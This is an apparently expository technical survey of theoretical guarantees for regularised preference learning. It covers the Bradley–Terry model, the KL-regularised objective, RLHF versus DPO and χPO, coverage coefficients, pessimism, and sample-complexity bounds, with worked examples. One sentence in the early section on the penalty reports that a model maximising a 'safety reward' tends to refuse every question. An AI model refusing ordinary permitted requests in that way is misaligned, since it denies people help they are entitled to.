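# Suboptimality guarantees for regularised learning from preferences

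## The learning problem and two ways to measure the loss

In learning from preferences, developers start with a language model that already writes passable answers, show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the model to give more of what people choose. Regularised versions add a penalty that keeps the adjusted model near the starting one. The choices are finite in number and noisy, so the trained model usually falls short of the best one available. A suboptimality guarantee is a theorem that puts an upper limit on this shortfall. The limit depends on the number of comparisons, the strength of the penalty, and which answers people saw.

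In the theory, a prompt x comes from a fixed distribution ρ, and a policy π, such as a language model, gives response a with probability π(a|x). The theory treats a whole response as one choice, although a language model writes it token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, consider this simplification reasonable because only the text already written changes from one token to the next. The learning problem is then a contextual bandit, a one-shot decision problem with a context, a choice and a reward.

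The data are n labelled pairs of responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a set-up in which a reference policy π_ref, usually the starting model, generates two independent responses to each prompt, and a person marks one as preferred. Each record is a triple (x, a₊, a₋): the prompt, the preferred response and the other response. The labels are comparisons rather than scores because people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one on an absolute scale, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) notes. The reference policy is also the policy from which the penalty measures deviation. Some work generates the responses from a different distribution, but most theorems use π_ref for both purposes.

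### From comparisons to rewards

To get from choices to something a model can maximise, nearly all of this theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model. It posits an unknown reward r(x,a) for every response, and sets P(a ≻ b | x), the probability that a person prefers a to b, at

σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x,b) − r(x,a))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin flip. An advantage of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, an advantage of 2 gives 88%, and an advantage of 5 gives over 99%. The assumption excludes cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

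The formula depends only on the difference in reward. If two responses to a prompt have rewards 1 and 0, people choose between them as they would if the rewards were 101 and 100. Comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a constant that can differ for each prompt, so even unlimited comparisons can't show whether all the answers to a prompt were good or all of them were bad.

This is harmless for choosing a policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by a function of the prompt alone, and proves that equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities and the same best policy under the penalised objective below. Recovering the reward itself requires a convention to choose one of the equivalent functions. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or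 K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are linear in known features of the response, and requires the coefficients to sum to zero.

### The penalised objective and its solution

Write J(π) for the expected true reward of a policy, averaged over prompts and over its own responses. The KL-regularised objective subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

J_β(π) = J(π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ log( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) ].

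The KL divergence is the log ratio between the two policies, averaged over responses from π. The regularisation strength is β > 0, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Several papers write η for 1/β, while *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses η for β itself. All formulas here use β.

Rafailov and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy in the region where the fitted reward is accurate and to preserve variety in the answers. Xiong and colleagues add that a model that only maximises a reward can be bad even when the reward is sensible. For example, a model that maximises a "safety reward" tends to refuse every question.

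The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Fix a prompt. The quantity to maximise is the average under π of r(x,a) − β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)). Rewrite r(x,a) as β log exp(r(x,a)/β) and merge the logarithms, which gives −β times the average of log[ π(a|x) / (π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x,a)/β)) ]. The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ_a π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x,a)/β), repairs that and leaves

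J_β(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π_β), with π_β(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x).

The policy π appears only in the last term, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best regularised policy is π_β, where π_β(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x,a)/β). This policy reweights the reference so that each extra β of reward multiplies a response's odds by e, about 2.7. It stays random for every positive β, and a response that has probability zero under the reference keeps probability zero whatever its reward.

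### Two routes to a policy: RLHF and DPO

The true reward is unknown, so a learner has to work with the comparisons. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) does this in two stages. It first fits a reward function r̂ from some class of candidates by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, which means minimising

−Σ log σ( r̂(x,a₊) − r̂(x,a₋) )

over the n labelled pairs. Then it searches for the policy that maximises the penalised objective with r̂ in place of r. For a language model nobody can compute Z(x), a sum over all possible responses. Developers therefore run a reinforcement learning algorithm, which draws responses from the current policy, scores them with r̂ minus the penalty, and shifts probability towards the higher scores.

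DPO (direct preference optimisation) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the formula for π_β and solve it for the reward:

r(x,a) = β log( π_β(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. It is exactly the kind of constant that comparisons cannot detect, and it cancels from the difference between two responses. Putting the expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with a trainable policy π where π_β stood, yields the DPO loss:

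−Σ log σ( β log[π(a₊|x)/π_ref(a₊|x)] − β log[π(a₋|x)/π_ref(a₋|x)] ).

Minimising it is ordinary classification on the fixed dataset, with the scaled log ratio serving as an implicit reward.

RLHF and DPO can produce the same policy, as a small example shows. Suppose one prompt has two responses, the reference gives each probability 1/2, β = 0.5, and the first response wins 6 of 10 comparisons. RLHF fits the reward difference d for which σ(d) = 0.6, so d = log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The best policy for that reward has log odds d/β ≈ 0.81, so it gives the first response with probability 0.69. DPO directly fits the policy whose log odds, scaled by β, equal 0.41, which also gives a probability of 0.69. The agreement depends on both methods having a class rich enough to fit these data exactly, and on the comparisons covering every response that matters.

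### Reward gap and regularised gap

There are two common ways to measure how much worse the learned policy π̂ is than it could have been. One is the reward gap, J(π*) − J(π̂), which is the expected true reward of a comparator policy π* minus that of π̂, with no penalty included. Huang and colleagues let the comparator be any policy of interest, while Zhu and colleagues use the policy that always gives the response with the highest reward.

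The regularised gap is J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂), the same kind of difference with each policy's penalty included. It equals β · KL(π̂‖π_β) averaged over prompts, as derived above, and is zero exactly when the learned policy equals the best regularised one.

The two measures can differ even with one prompt and two responses. Suppose the true rewards are 1 and 0, the reference is uniform, and β = 0.5. The best regularised policy gives the better response with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. Its regularised gap is zero by definition, but it gives the worse response about 12% of the time, so its reward gap is about 0.12 against a comparator that always picks the better response. The table adds three other policies, including the one fitted above from 6 wins in 10.

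| Policy | Probability of better response | KL from reference | Penalised score | Reward gap | Regularised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Fitted from 6 wins in 10 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Best regularised | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Always the better response | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The fitted policy and the one that always picks the better response have nearly the same regularised gap, but their reward gaps are 0.31 and zero. The regularised gap penalises a policy for favouring the better response too strongly as well as too weakly, but favouring it too strongly is not an error for someone who cares only about the quality of the answers.

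Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, point out that RLHF and DPO both aim at the regularised objective, so a bound on their reward gap needs an extra term for the mismatch. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, stress that the definition of the regularised gap depends on the penalty. In the example, the policy that always picks the better response has a regularised gap of 0.06 at β = 0.5 and 0.95 at β = 2. Readers comparing theorems should first check which gap each one bounds, particularly since the regularised gap can shrink faster as data accumulate.

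### Divergences and coverage

KL is an f-divergence. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence of π from π_ref is the average of f(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) over responses drawn from the reference. The function f(z) = z log z gives KL, and f(z) = |z − 1|/2 gives total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two policies assign to any set of responses. Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, with f(z) = (z − 1)²/2. If the reference gives some response one time in a thousand and a policy gives it half the time, the KL divergence is about 2.8 and the chi-squared divergence is about 125. Doubling the ratio from 500 to 1,000 barely changes its logarithm but quadruples its square.

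Ratios of this kind matter because the fitted reward is trustworthy only where there are comparisons. A coverage coefficient measures how much more often a policy gives certain responses than the data do (the literature also uses the word "concentrability"). The worst-case version is the largest ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over all prompts and responses; Zhao and colleagues use it, as do Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. Huang and colleagues average the ratio over the policy's own responses:

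C^π = E_π[ π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ],

which equals 1 plus twice their chi-squared divergence.

The average can be far smaller than the maximum. If the reference gives a response once in 100,000 times and a policy gives it once in 100, the worst-case coefficient is 1,000, but the average one is about 11 because the policy rarely gives that response. The KL divergence is only 0.06. Song and colleagues warn that a policy can be close to the reference in KL and still have very large ratios on a few responses, so a small KL divergence does not by itself guarantee that a reward fitted on the reference's responses will be accurate on the policy's.

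The strength of a coverage assumption also depends on which policies the data must cover. Single-policy coverage requires the data to cover only the comparator, while all-policy coverage requires them to cover every candidate policy. Suppose the reference policy gives response A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%, and the comparator always answers A. The comparator's coefficient is 2. But if the candidates include the policy that always answers C, the all-policy coefficient is at least 1,000, even though C may be a terrible answer and that policy not worth comparing against.

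The difference is very large for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Some of them must have reference probability of at most one in 10^470, so a coefficient that covers every policy is at least 10^470. Song and colleagues therefore also study an intermediate condition, which requires coverage only of policies within a given KL distance of the reference.

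Counting each response separately is a strict standard, since a reward model generalises from one response to similar ones. Zhao and colleagues also define a coefficient that allows for this. It measures how far two candidate reward functions can disagree about a given response, relative to their average squared disagreement on the data. If every candidate depends on only a few features of a response, comparisons between common responses can determine the reward of a rare one.

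### Realisability and pessimism

Realisability is the assumption that the class being fitted contains the correct candidate. For a method that fits rewards, the class must contain the true reward, up to the constant that cannot be determined from comparisons. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, while every candidate reward is a coefficient times the length. No coefficient reproduces a preference that rises and then falls, so realisability fails, and more comparisons of the same kind will not necessarily remove the resulting error. For a method that fits policies directly, the policy class must contain the best regularised policy. Huang and colleagues observe that the two requirements are equivalent in their setting, through the same substitution that produces the DPO loss.

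Pessimism addresses poor coverage by scoring a response lower when the data leave its reward uncertain. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with directly observed rewards instead of comparisons. One option always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. If the data contain 900 trials of the first option and a single trial of the second, which happened to give 1, the average rewards are 0.5 and 1. A learner that chooses the option with the higher average therefore picks the worse one because of a single lucky draw.

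Their remedy is to subtract a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. At a 10% failure level, the penalty is about 0.05 for the steady option and about 1.36 for the other. The scores become 0.45 and −0.36, so the learner chooses correctly. Ji and colleagues apply the same idea to the regularised problem by using the penalised rewards in the closed-form solution, so that π̂(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) exp((average reward − penalty)/β).

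Comparisons give information only about relative rewards, so Xiong and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a response relative to a baseline, such as the average response of the reference policy. Huang and colleagues build pessimism into the regulariser. They replace the KL penalty with one that includes the chi-squared divergence, because this divergence tracks how well a reward fitted on the reference's responses carries over to another policy. Much of the later theory depends on whether the ordinary KL penalty already supplies enough pessimism.

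### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" means

Most guarantees in this field bound the gap with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability is over the draw of the dataset, meaning which prompts came up, which responses the reference generated and how people happened to choose. If a thousand teams each collected their own n comparisons and applied the method with δ = 0.05, the bound would hold for at least 950 of them on average. A team cannot tell from the bound whether it is one of those for which the bound fails, and the theorem gives no assurance in that case.

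The gap is an average over prompts, so the 95% in the guarantee does not refer to a share of prompts either. A policy with a small gap may still do badly on a few of them.

The proofs usually define one favourable event and then reason deterministically within it. In Ji and colleagues' proof, the event is that every estimated reward lies within its penalty of the true one and every response appears roughly as often as expected. Huang and colleagues use a single event that covers all comparators at once, so the guarantee still holds in full if the comparator is chosen after seeing the data. Higher confidence tends to loosen the bound only a little, because the failure probability δ typically enters through log(1/δ), which rises from 3.0 to 7.6 when δ falls from 5% to 0.05%. Some theorems instead bound the average gap over datasets. Rashidinejad and colleagues convert a high-probability bound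 into this form by setting δ to 1/n. With rewards between 0 and 1, the datasets where the event fails can then add only a small multiple of 1/n to the average.

### Four sources of loss

The reward gap of a learned policy has four sources, and the two-response example shows the first two. Statistical error comes from having finitely many noisy choices. In the example, the true reward difference is 1, so the better response should win 73% of comparisons, but it won only 6 of 10 in the sample and the learned policy favoured it too little. Regularisation leaves a gap even with unlimited data, which in the example is 0.12 when the learner finds π_β exactly. Poor coverage matters when the policy moves to responses that rarely appeared in the comparisons, where a reward that fits the data well may be badly wrong. Misspecification means that the true reward or the best regularised policy lies outside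 the class, or that people do not choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

In the bounds of Nika and colleagues, the loss caused by the penalty and the error from an unrealisable reward are separate terms, while coverage multiplies the statistical error.

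## Upper bounds, first step: how far the fitted reward can be from the true one

Proofs of upper bounds for RLHF and DPO usually start with the statistical error in the fitted reward, before any policy comes in. Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the proofs bound the error in the difference between two responses. Write Δ = r(x,a) − r(x,b) for the true difference and Δ̂ for the fitted one. Suppose that the true rewards lie between 0 and R, and that the learner picks the most likely of N candidate reward functions, one of which is correct up to a constant for each prompt. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

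E[(Δ̂ − Δ)²] ≤ K(R) · log(N/δ) / n.

The average is over prompts and pairs of responses drawn from the same distribution as the data, and K(R) depends only on the reward range. For DPO, the candidates are the implicit rewards of the policies in the class, so N is the number of policies. The proof first shows that the preference probabilities estimated by maximum likelihood are nearly correct, and then uses this to bound the error in the fitted reward.

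### From likelihood to preference probabilities

Each candidate reward predicts how often a beats b. The proof measures the distance between a predicted win probability q and the true one p by the squared Hellinger distance,

H² = (√p − √q)² + (√(1−p) − √(1−q))²,

which is zero when the two agree and about 0.01 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues use a classical result about maximum likelihood: with probability at least 1 − δ, the average H² of the fitted model is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n.

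A candidate's likelihood ratio is the probability it gave to the observed choices divided by the probability the true model gave them. For a single comparison, the square root of this ratio has expectation 1 − h/2, where h is the candidate's average H². The comparisons are independent, so for n of them the expectation is (1 − h/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nh/2). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds N/δ times its expectation with probability at most δ/N. Summing these failure probabilities over the N candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's root likelihood ratio is at most (N/δ)e^(−nh/2). The maximum-likelihood candidate has a ratio of at least 1, because the true model is also a candidate. Its h therefore satisfies 1 ≤ (N/δ)e^(−nh/2), which rearranges to h ≤ 2 log(N/δ)/n.

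With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, the bound on h is about 0.0034. For two responses that win equally often, this allows an error of up to about 6 percentage points in the predicted win rate. The last step of the proof needs realisability, because if the true model is missing from the class, the winner's ratio can be below 1 and the inequality no longer follows.

The bound depends on the class size only through its logarithm, but for a language model that logarithm is still enormous. A billion parameters of 16 bits each allow 2^(16 billion) settings, whose natural logarithm is about 11 billion. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model of about a billion parameters on about 93,000 comparisons. Counting every setting as a candidate would give a bound on h of about 240,000, although H² can never exceed 2. For large networks, the formula is therefore informative only if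 some much smaller class describes what training can reach.

### From preference probabilities to reward differences

Accurate probabilities imply accurate rewards only where the logistic curve is steep. Its slope at a reward difference z is

σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)),

which is 0.25 at z = 0 and 0.0066 at z = 5. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 lifts the better response's win rate from 50% to 73%. Raising it from 4 to 5 lifts the win rate from 98.2% to 99.3%, so in 100 comparisons the two hypotheses predict about two upsets and about one. Where one response nearly always wins, people's choices say very little about how much better it is.

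If the candidates also keep their rewards between 0 and R, both the true and the fitted differences lie between −R and R. The slope there is at least 1/κ, with κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R), so an error in probability can grow by a factor of at most κ when it becomes an error in reward. The error in probability is never larger than H. Squaring and inserting the likelihood bound gives

E[(Δ̂ − Δ)²] ≤ 2κ² log(N/δ)/n,

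and the constant grows like e^(2R).

Huang and colleagues have a larger constant. Their appendix lemma bounds the squared error by 128 R² e^(4R) log(N/δ)/n. It allows implicit rewards outside the range and clips their differences at ±2R. Their proof sketch has e^(2R) in the bound on the same squared error, but e^(4R) is consistent with their main theorem. Taking the square root turns e^(4R)/n into e^(2R)/√n, which matches the theorem's e^(2R) factor on a term of order 1/√n.

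At least some of this growth is real, because it appears even in the simplest case, a single pair of responses whose true reward difference is R. The observed win rate over n comparisons has variance σ′(R)/n. Converting the win rate to a reward difference divides the standard error by σ′(R), so the estimated difference has a standard error of about √(κ/n). The number of comparisons needed for a fixed accuracy therefore grows like e^R. The table compares this number with those from the two general bounds, using an error target of 0.1 throughout and, for the bounds, a million candidates and δ = 0.05.

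| Reward range R | Win rate at a difference of R | Comparisons needed for one pair | Required by the bound with κ² | Required by Huang and colleagues' lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 510 | 87,000 | 12 million |
| 2 | 88.1% | 950 | 305,000 | 2.6 billion |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2,200 | 1.6 million | 320 billion |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5,700 | 11 million | 31 trillion |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 | 76 million | 2.6 quadrillion |

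Going from R = 1 to R = 5 multiplies the requirement by about 30 for one pair, by about 870 with κ², and by about 220 million with the lemma. Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model, and the single-pair case supports this, though with a much smaller exponent than theirs. The general bounds are also worst cases in that they treat every pair as if it were on the flattest part of the curve, while many pairs in a real dataset may be close to even.

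The exponential comes from reducing the feedback to a win or a loss. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study data in which every response has a numerical score, and fit the differences between scores for the same prompt by least squares. Their bound for a finite class also contains log(N/δ) divided by the amount of data, but the range enters only through squares and products. With the noise held fixed, increasing the range from 1 to 5 multiplies the bound by at most 25. Part of the bound shrinks only with the number of prompts, so collecting new prompts helps more than collecting more scored answers to the same ones. Taking differences also cancels the shift in scores when a grader is generous on some prompts and harsh on others, whereas the bound for fitting the scores directly keeps an error term if the class can't represent that shift.

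### Linear rewards and the confidence ellipsoid

Zhu and colleagues avoid counting candidates by assuming that the reward is linear, r(x,a) = ⟨θ*, φ(x,a)⟩, where φ(x,a) is a known vector of d features and θ* holds the unknown coefficients. For a language model, the features usually come from the network with its last layer removed. Let v_i be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison i. The covariance of feature differences is the matrix

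Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ v_i v_iᵀ.

It turns an error in the coefficients into an error in rewards. If the fitted coefficients are off by e = θ̂ − θ*, then eᵀΣe is the average of ⟨e, v_i⟩² over the data, which is the average squared error of the reward differences on the sampled pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for some universal constant c,

√(eᵀΣe) ≤ c · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ),

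where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences. The number of features has taken the place of log N, and 1/γ² that of κ².

The proof compares the noise in the data with the curvature of the loss. The second derivative of the average loss is a sum of the same terms v_i v_iᵀ that make up Σ, each weighted by the logistic slope at that pair, so it is at least γ times Σ in every direction. At the true coefficients θ*, the gradient of the loss is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and its size relative to Σ is about √(d/n). Dividing this noise by the curvature shows that the minimiser is within roughly √(d/n)/γ of θ*.

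Zhu and colleagues define γ slightly inconsistently. If features have length at most L and coefficients length at most B, rewards lie between −LB and LB, so two of them can differ by as much as 2LB. The lemma evaluates the slope at LB, but their later theorems, on rankings split into pairs and on nonlinear rewards, use 2LB. Using 2LB is safer, and makes 1/γ² grow like e^(4LB). This equals e^(2R) for a reward range of R = 2LB, so it matches the bound with κ².

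The √(d/n) rate means that four times as many comparisons halve the error, but a small error can still require a lot of data. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 0.2. Dividing by the slope for R = 1 gives about 1, which is as large as the whole reward range, even before including the constant c.

The bound confines θ* to an ellipsoid around θ̂. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions in which the compared responses often differed and long in directions in which they rarely did. Suppose the features are length and tone, the pairs often differ in length, and Σ is 1 in the direction of length and 0.01 in the direction of tone. The coefficient on tone is then ten times as uncertain as the coefficient on length. If tone never differs within a pair, only the prior bound B limits its coefficient. Zhu and colleagues handle this by adding a small multiple λ of the identity matrix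 to Σ, which adds a term λB² under the square root. A λ of about (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n) keeps the rate unchanged.

Annotators often rank several responses at once instead of two. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting each ranking of K responses into all its pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, keeps the same error bound. Maximum likelihood on the whole rankings has a smaller variance than the pairwise method for large n. Its proven bound on the unsquared error is K² times larger, but Zhu and colleagues suspect that their analysis is loose.

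### Plain and pessimistic maximum likelihood

A small average error on the sampled pairs does not guarantee a good policy, because one misleading comparison can spoil the choice, as with the single lucky draw described earlier. Suppose three responses A, B and C have true rewards 1, 0 and 0. One comparison is between A and C, and all the others are between A and B. C wins its comparison with probability 27%. If it does, maximum likelihood places C above A, unless the bound on rewards is very tight, because no other comparison involves C. As people compare A with B more times, the average error over the data goes to zero, but a learner that picks the response with the highest fitted reward still has an expected reward gap of at least 0.27.

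Zhu and colleagues construct a linear problem with four responses and prove that the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected gap of at least 0.1 for every n > 1. In the same problem, a pessimistic version of maximum likelihood has a gap of at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n, with probability at least 1 − δ. Both methods use the same data and the same fitted coefficients, so the improvement comes entirely from how the learner treats uncertainty.

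The pessimistic version scores each policy by the worst coefficients in the ellipsoid. If u is the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector, and f is the radius of the ellipsoid, the score works out to

⟨θ̂, u⟩ − f · √( uᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u ).

The learner returns the policy with the highest score. In the example, the penalty on A shrinks like 1/√n, because A is compared with B many times, while the penalty on C does not shrink.

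The reference vector is included because comparisons can't determine the level of the rewards. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second coefficient. Without a reference vector, the uncertainty of the first response would include the unknown first coefficient and become arbitrarily large as λ goes to zero, even though that coefficient doesn't affect the choice. Subtracting (1, 0) from the features removes that coefficient. Their rule of thumb is to subtract the most common feature vector in the data.

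The reward gap is then at most a constant times f · √(u*ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u*), where u* belongs to the comparator. The condition is single-policy coverage measured in features, so a response that never appeared in the data can still count as covered. Zhu and colleagues prove that, over the whole family of such problems, no method can improve the dependence on d, n and this coverage term by more than a constant factor. Nobody can run the algorithm as stated for a neural network, so they suggest approximations, and regard the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy as one of them.

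### General reward classes

When Zhu and colleagues extend this proof to rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters, the error bound gains a term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and does not vanish as n grows. They leave removing this term as an open problem. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) avoids it by building the confidence set from the likelihood itself instead of from distances between parameters.

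Their algorithm first finds the reward with the highest likelihood and keeps every reward in the class whose log-likelihood is within a tolerance ζ of the maximum. For an infinite class, the bracketing number replaces N. A bracket is a pair of functions, one below the other and at most ε apart, and the bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets needed to enclose the predicted preference probabilities of every reward in the class. Zhan and colleagues set ε = 1/n and make ζ proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of this number to δ. For linear rewards, the logarithm of the bracketing number is of order d log(BL/ε), so ζ scales with the dimension d up to a logarithmic factor.

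The algorithm then returns the policy whose advantage over a reference distribution of responses is largest under the least favourable reward in the set. To bound its reward gap, Zhan and colleagues define a coverage coefficient that depends on the reward class:

C_r = the largest value, over rewards r′ in the class, of E_(a∼π*, b∼ref)[Δ − Δ′] / √( E_data[(Δ − Δ′)²] ),

or zero if that value is negative. Here Δ′ is the reward difference under r′. The numerator is how far r′ can misjudge the comparator's advantage over the reference distribution, and the denominator is how visible the mistake is in the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward gap is at most

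c · C_r · κ · √( log(bracketing number/δ) / n ).

The factor κ is the inverse of the smallest slope, as before, so the required number of comparisons grows like e^(2R).

Suppose the data contain answers of 100 and 200 words, equally often and independently within each pair, and the comparator always writes 300 words. The ratio of probabilities is infinite because no 300-word answer appears in the data. But if every reward in the class is a coefficient times the length, C_r is at most 150/√5,000, or about 2.1, because any error in the coefficient shows up in comparisons between 100-word and 200-word answers. The extrapolation depends on realisability, which we can't test beyond 200 words with these data.

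C_r is at most the square root of the worst-case probability ratio if the reference distribution generated one side of the pairs. For linear rewards, it is no larger than Zhu and colleagues' feature-based coefficient when both use the sampled pairs in the denominator, so the theorem recovers their result up to logarithmic factors. When the comparator is the reference distribution, C_r is zero, and the theorem guarantees, on the favourable event, a policy at least as good as the one that generated the data. Searching for the best policy against the worst reward in the set is computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues propose replacing the constraint with a penalty in practice.

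They also show that the coefficient has to measure coverage over whole responses. A policy can have a probability ratio of at most 2 at every step and still have a ratio of 2^100, about 10^30, over a response of 100 steps. Coverage at each step is not enough when people judge only finished responses. For any method, there are problems with good step-by-step coverage where the expected gap stays above a fixed level however large n becomes, even when the true reward is a sum of rewards for single steps.

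### The curvature of the loss

The flatness of the logistic curve loosens all these bounds, which raises the question of whether another loss would do better. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) answer this in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* for methods that fit a policy directly to preferences. For a base policy μ, let z be log(π/μ) for the preferred response minus log(π/μ) for the other response. With μ = π_ref, DPO minimises the logistic loss −log σ(βz), while IPO (identity preference optimisation) minimises the squared loss (z − τ)² with a fixed target τ.

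Their benchmark π* is a policy in the class that minimises the expected loss separately for every prompt and pair of responses. For DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences, it is the best regularised policy. They assume that, near π*, the expected loss of a policy π exceeds its minimum by at least a first-order term plus m/2 times the average squared difference between the z-values of π and π*, where m is the curvature. The first-order term can't be negative, since π* is optimal for every pair. So if a policy's expected loss is within ε of the minimum, its average squared error in z is at most 2ε/m. This bound serves the same purpose as the one on E[(Δ̂ − Δ)²].

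The theorem turns this into a bound on the policy:

E_x[KL(π*‖π)] ≤ √(ε/m) + √(Cε/m) + (e^W/2) · Cε/m.

C is a coverage coefficient that compares the squared error under π* with that under the data, and W bounds the absolute value of z. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. The curvature of DPO's loss is β²σ′(βz), which is about 30 times smaller at an implicit reward difference of 5 than at 1 and keeps falling exponentially as the difference grows. DPO also has no built-in limit on z. If one response won all of its comparisons, DPO's loss keeps falling as z grows, whereas a squared loss penalises overshooting the target. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the squared loss is preferable in this respect, and a summarisation experiment they ran also favours it.

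The theorem is better suited to comparing losses than to predicting how much data a method needs. The factor e^W remains in the last term for every loss. Taken literally, the assumptions also require W to be at least four times the largest absolute log probability of any response. For the 100-token responses counted earlier, W would have to exceed 4,300. Agarwal and colleagues also use a generic excess loss ε of order 1/√n, so the leading terms shrink only like n^(−1/4), whereas the likelihood argument gives a root-mean-square reward error of order 1/√n for the logistic loss.

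The squared loss also relies on a different model of people's preferences. It recovers a reward when the chance of preferring a to b is 1/2 plus half the reward difference, which Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic than Bradley–Terry. Suppose that people follow Bradley–Terry and that three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Up to scale, the squared loss's target differences are 0.46 between neighbours and 0.76 between the best and the worst. The two smaller differences add up to 0.92 rather than 0.76, so no reward function, and hence no policy, can match all three targets. Realisability therefore fails, and the theorem's guarantee for the squared loss no longer applies.

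## Upper bounds, second step: how reward error and the penalty combine

The second half of an upper-bound proof has to convert the reward error on the data into a bound on the reward gap, because a small error on the data does not guarantee a good policy. The main example here is chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which Huang and colleagues obtained by changing one function in the DPO loss. The proof for χPO is short because its penalty includes the chi-squared divergence.

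The mean squared error of the fitted reward differences is ε² = E[(Δ̂ − Δ)²], where both responses come from the reference policy. The likelihood argument bounds ε² by a constant times log(N/δ)/n, where N is the number of candidates. The averaged coverage coefficient of a policy π is C^π = E_π[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)], written C* for the comparator and Ĉ for the learned policy.

### Moving the error from the data to a policy

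Suppose that response a now comes from some policy π, while b still comes from the reference policy. The average error under this new distribution is a weighted average under the old one:

E_(a∼π, b∼ref)|Δ̂ − Δ| = E_(a,b∼ref)[ (π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) · |Δ̂ − Δ| ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The root mean square of the error is ε. The mean square of the ratio under the reference policy equals C^π, because one of the two factors π/π_ref turns an average over the reference into an average over π. So

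E_(a∼π, b∼ref)|Δ̂ − Δ| ≤ √(C^π) · ε.

For example, suppose the fitted reward is 1 too high on a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, and correct on all others. Then ε is about 0.14. A policy that always gives this response has a coefficient C^π of 100, so the bound is 1.4, while the actual average error is 0.99. The bound is nearly tight in bad cases like this one. The proof keeps the reference policy's response as the baseline because drawing both responses from π would put a factor of C^π in the bound instead of its square root.

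### A bound that requires covering every policy

Consider first a learner that picks the policy with the highest fitted reward and uses no penalty. The comparator's fitted reward is then no higher than the learned policy's, so any reward gap must come from errors in the two fitted rewards:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_(π*,ref)[Δ − Δ̂] + E_(π̂,ref)[Δ̂ − Δ] ≤ (√C* + √Ĉ) · ε.

Ĉ is difficult to control because the learned policy depends on the data, whereas the comparator is fixed in advance. A learner that favours high fitted rewards may select responses where the fitted reward is most wrong. Without further information, the only safe choice is to replace Ĉ by C_max, the largest coefficient of any policy in the class, and the bound then requires all-policy coverage.

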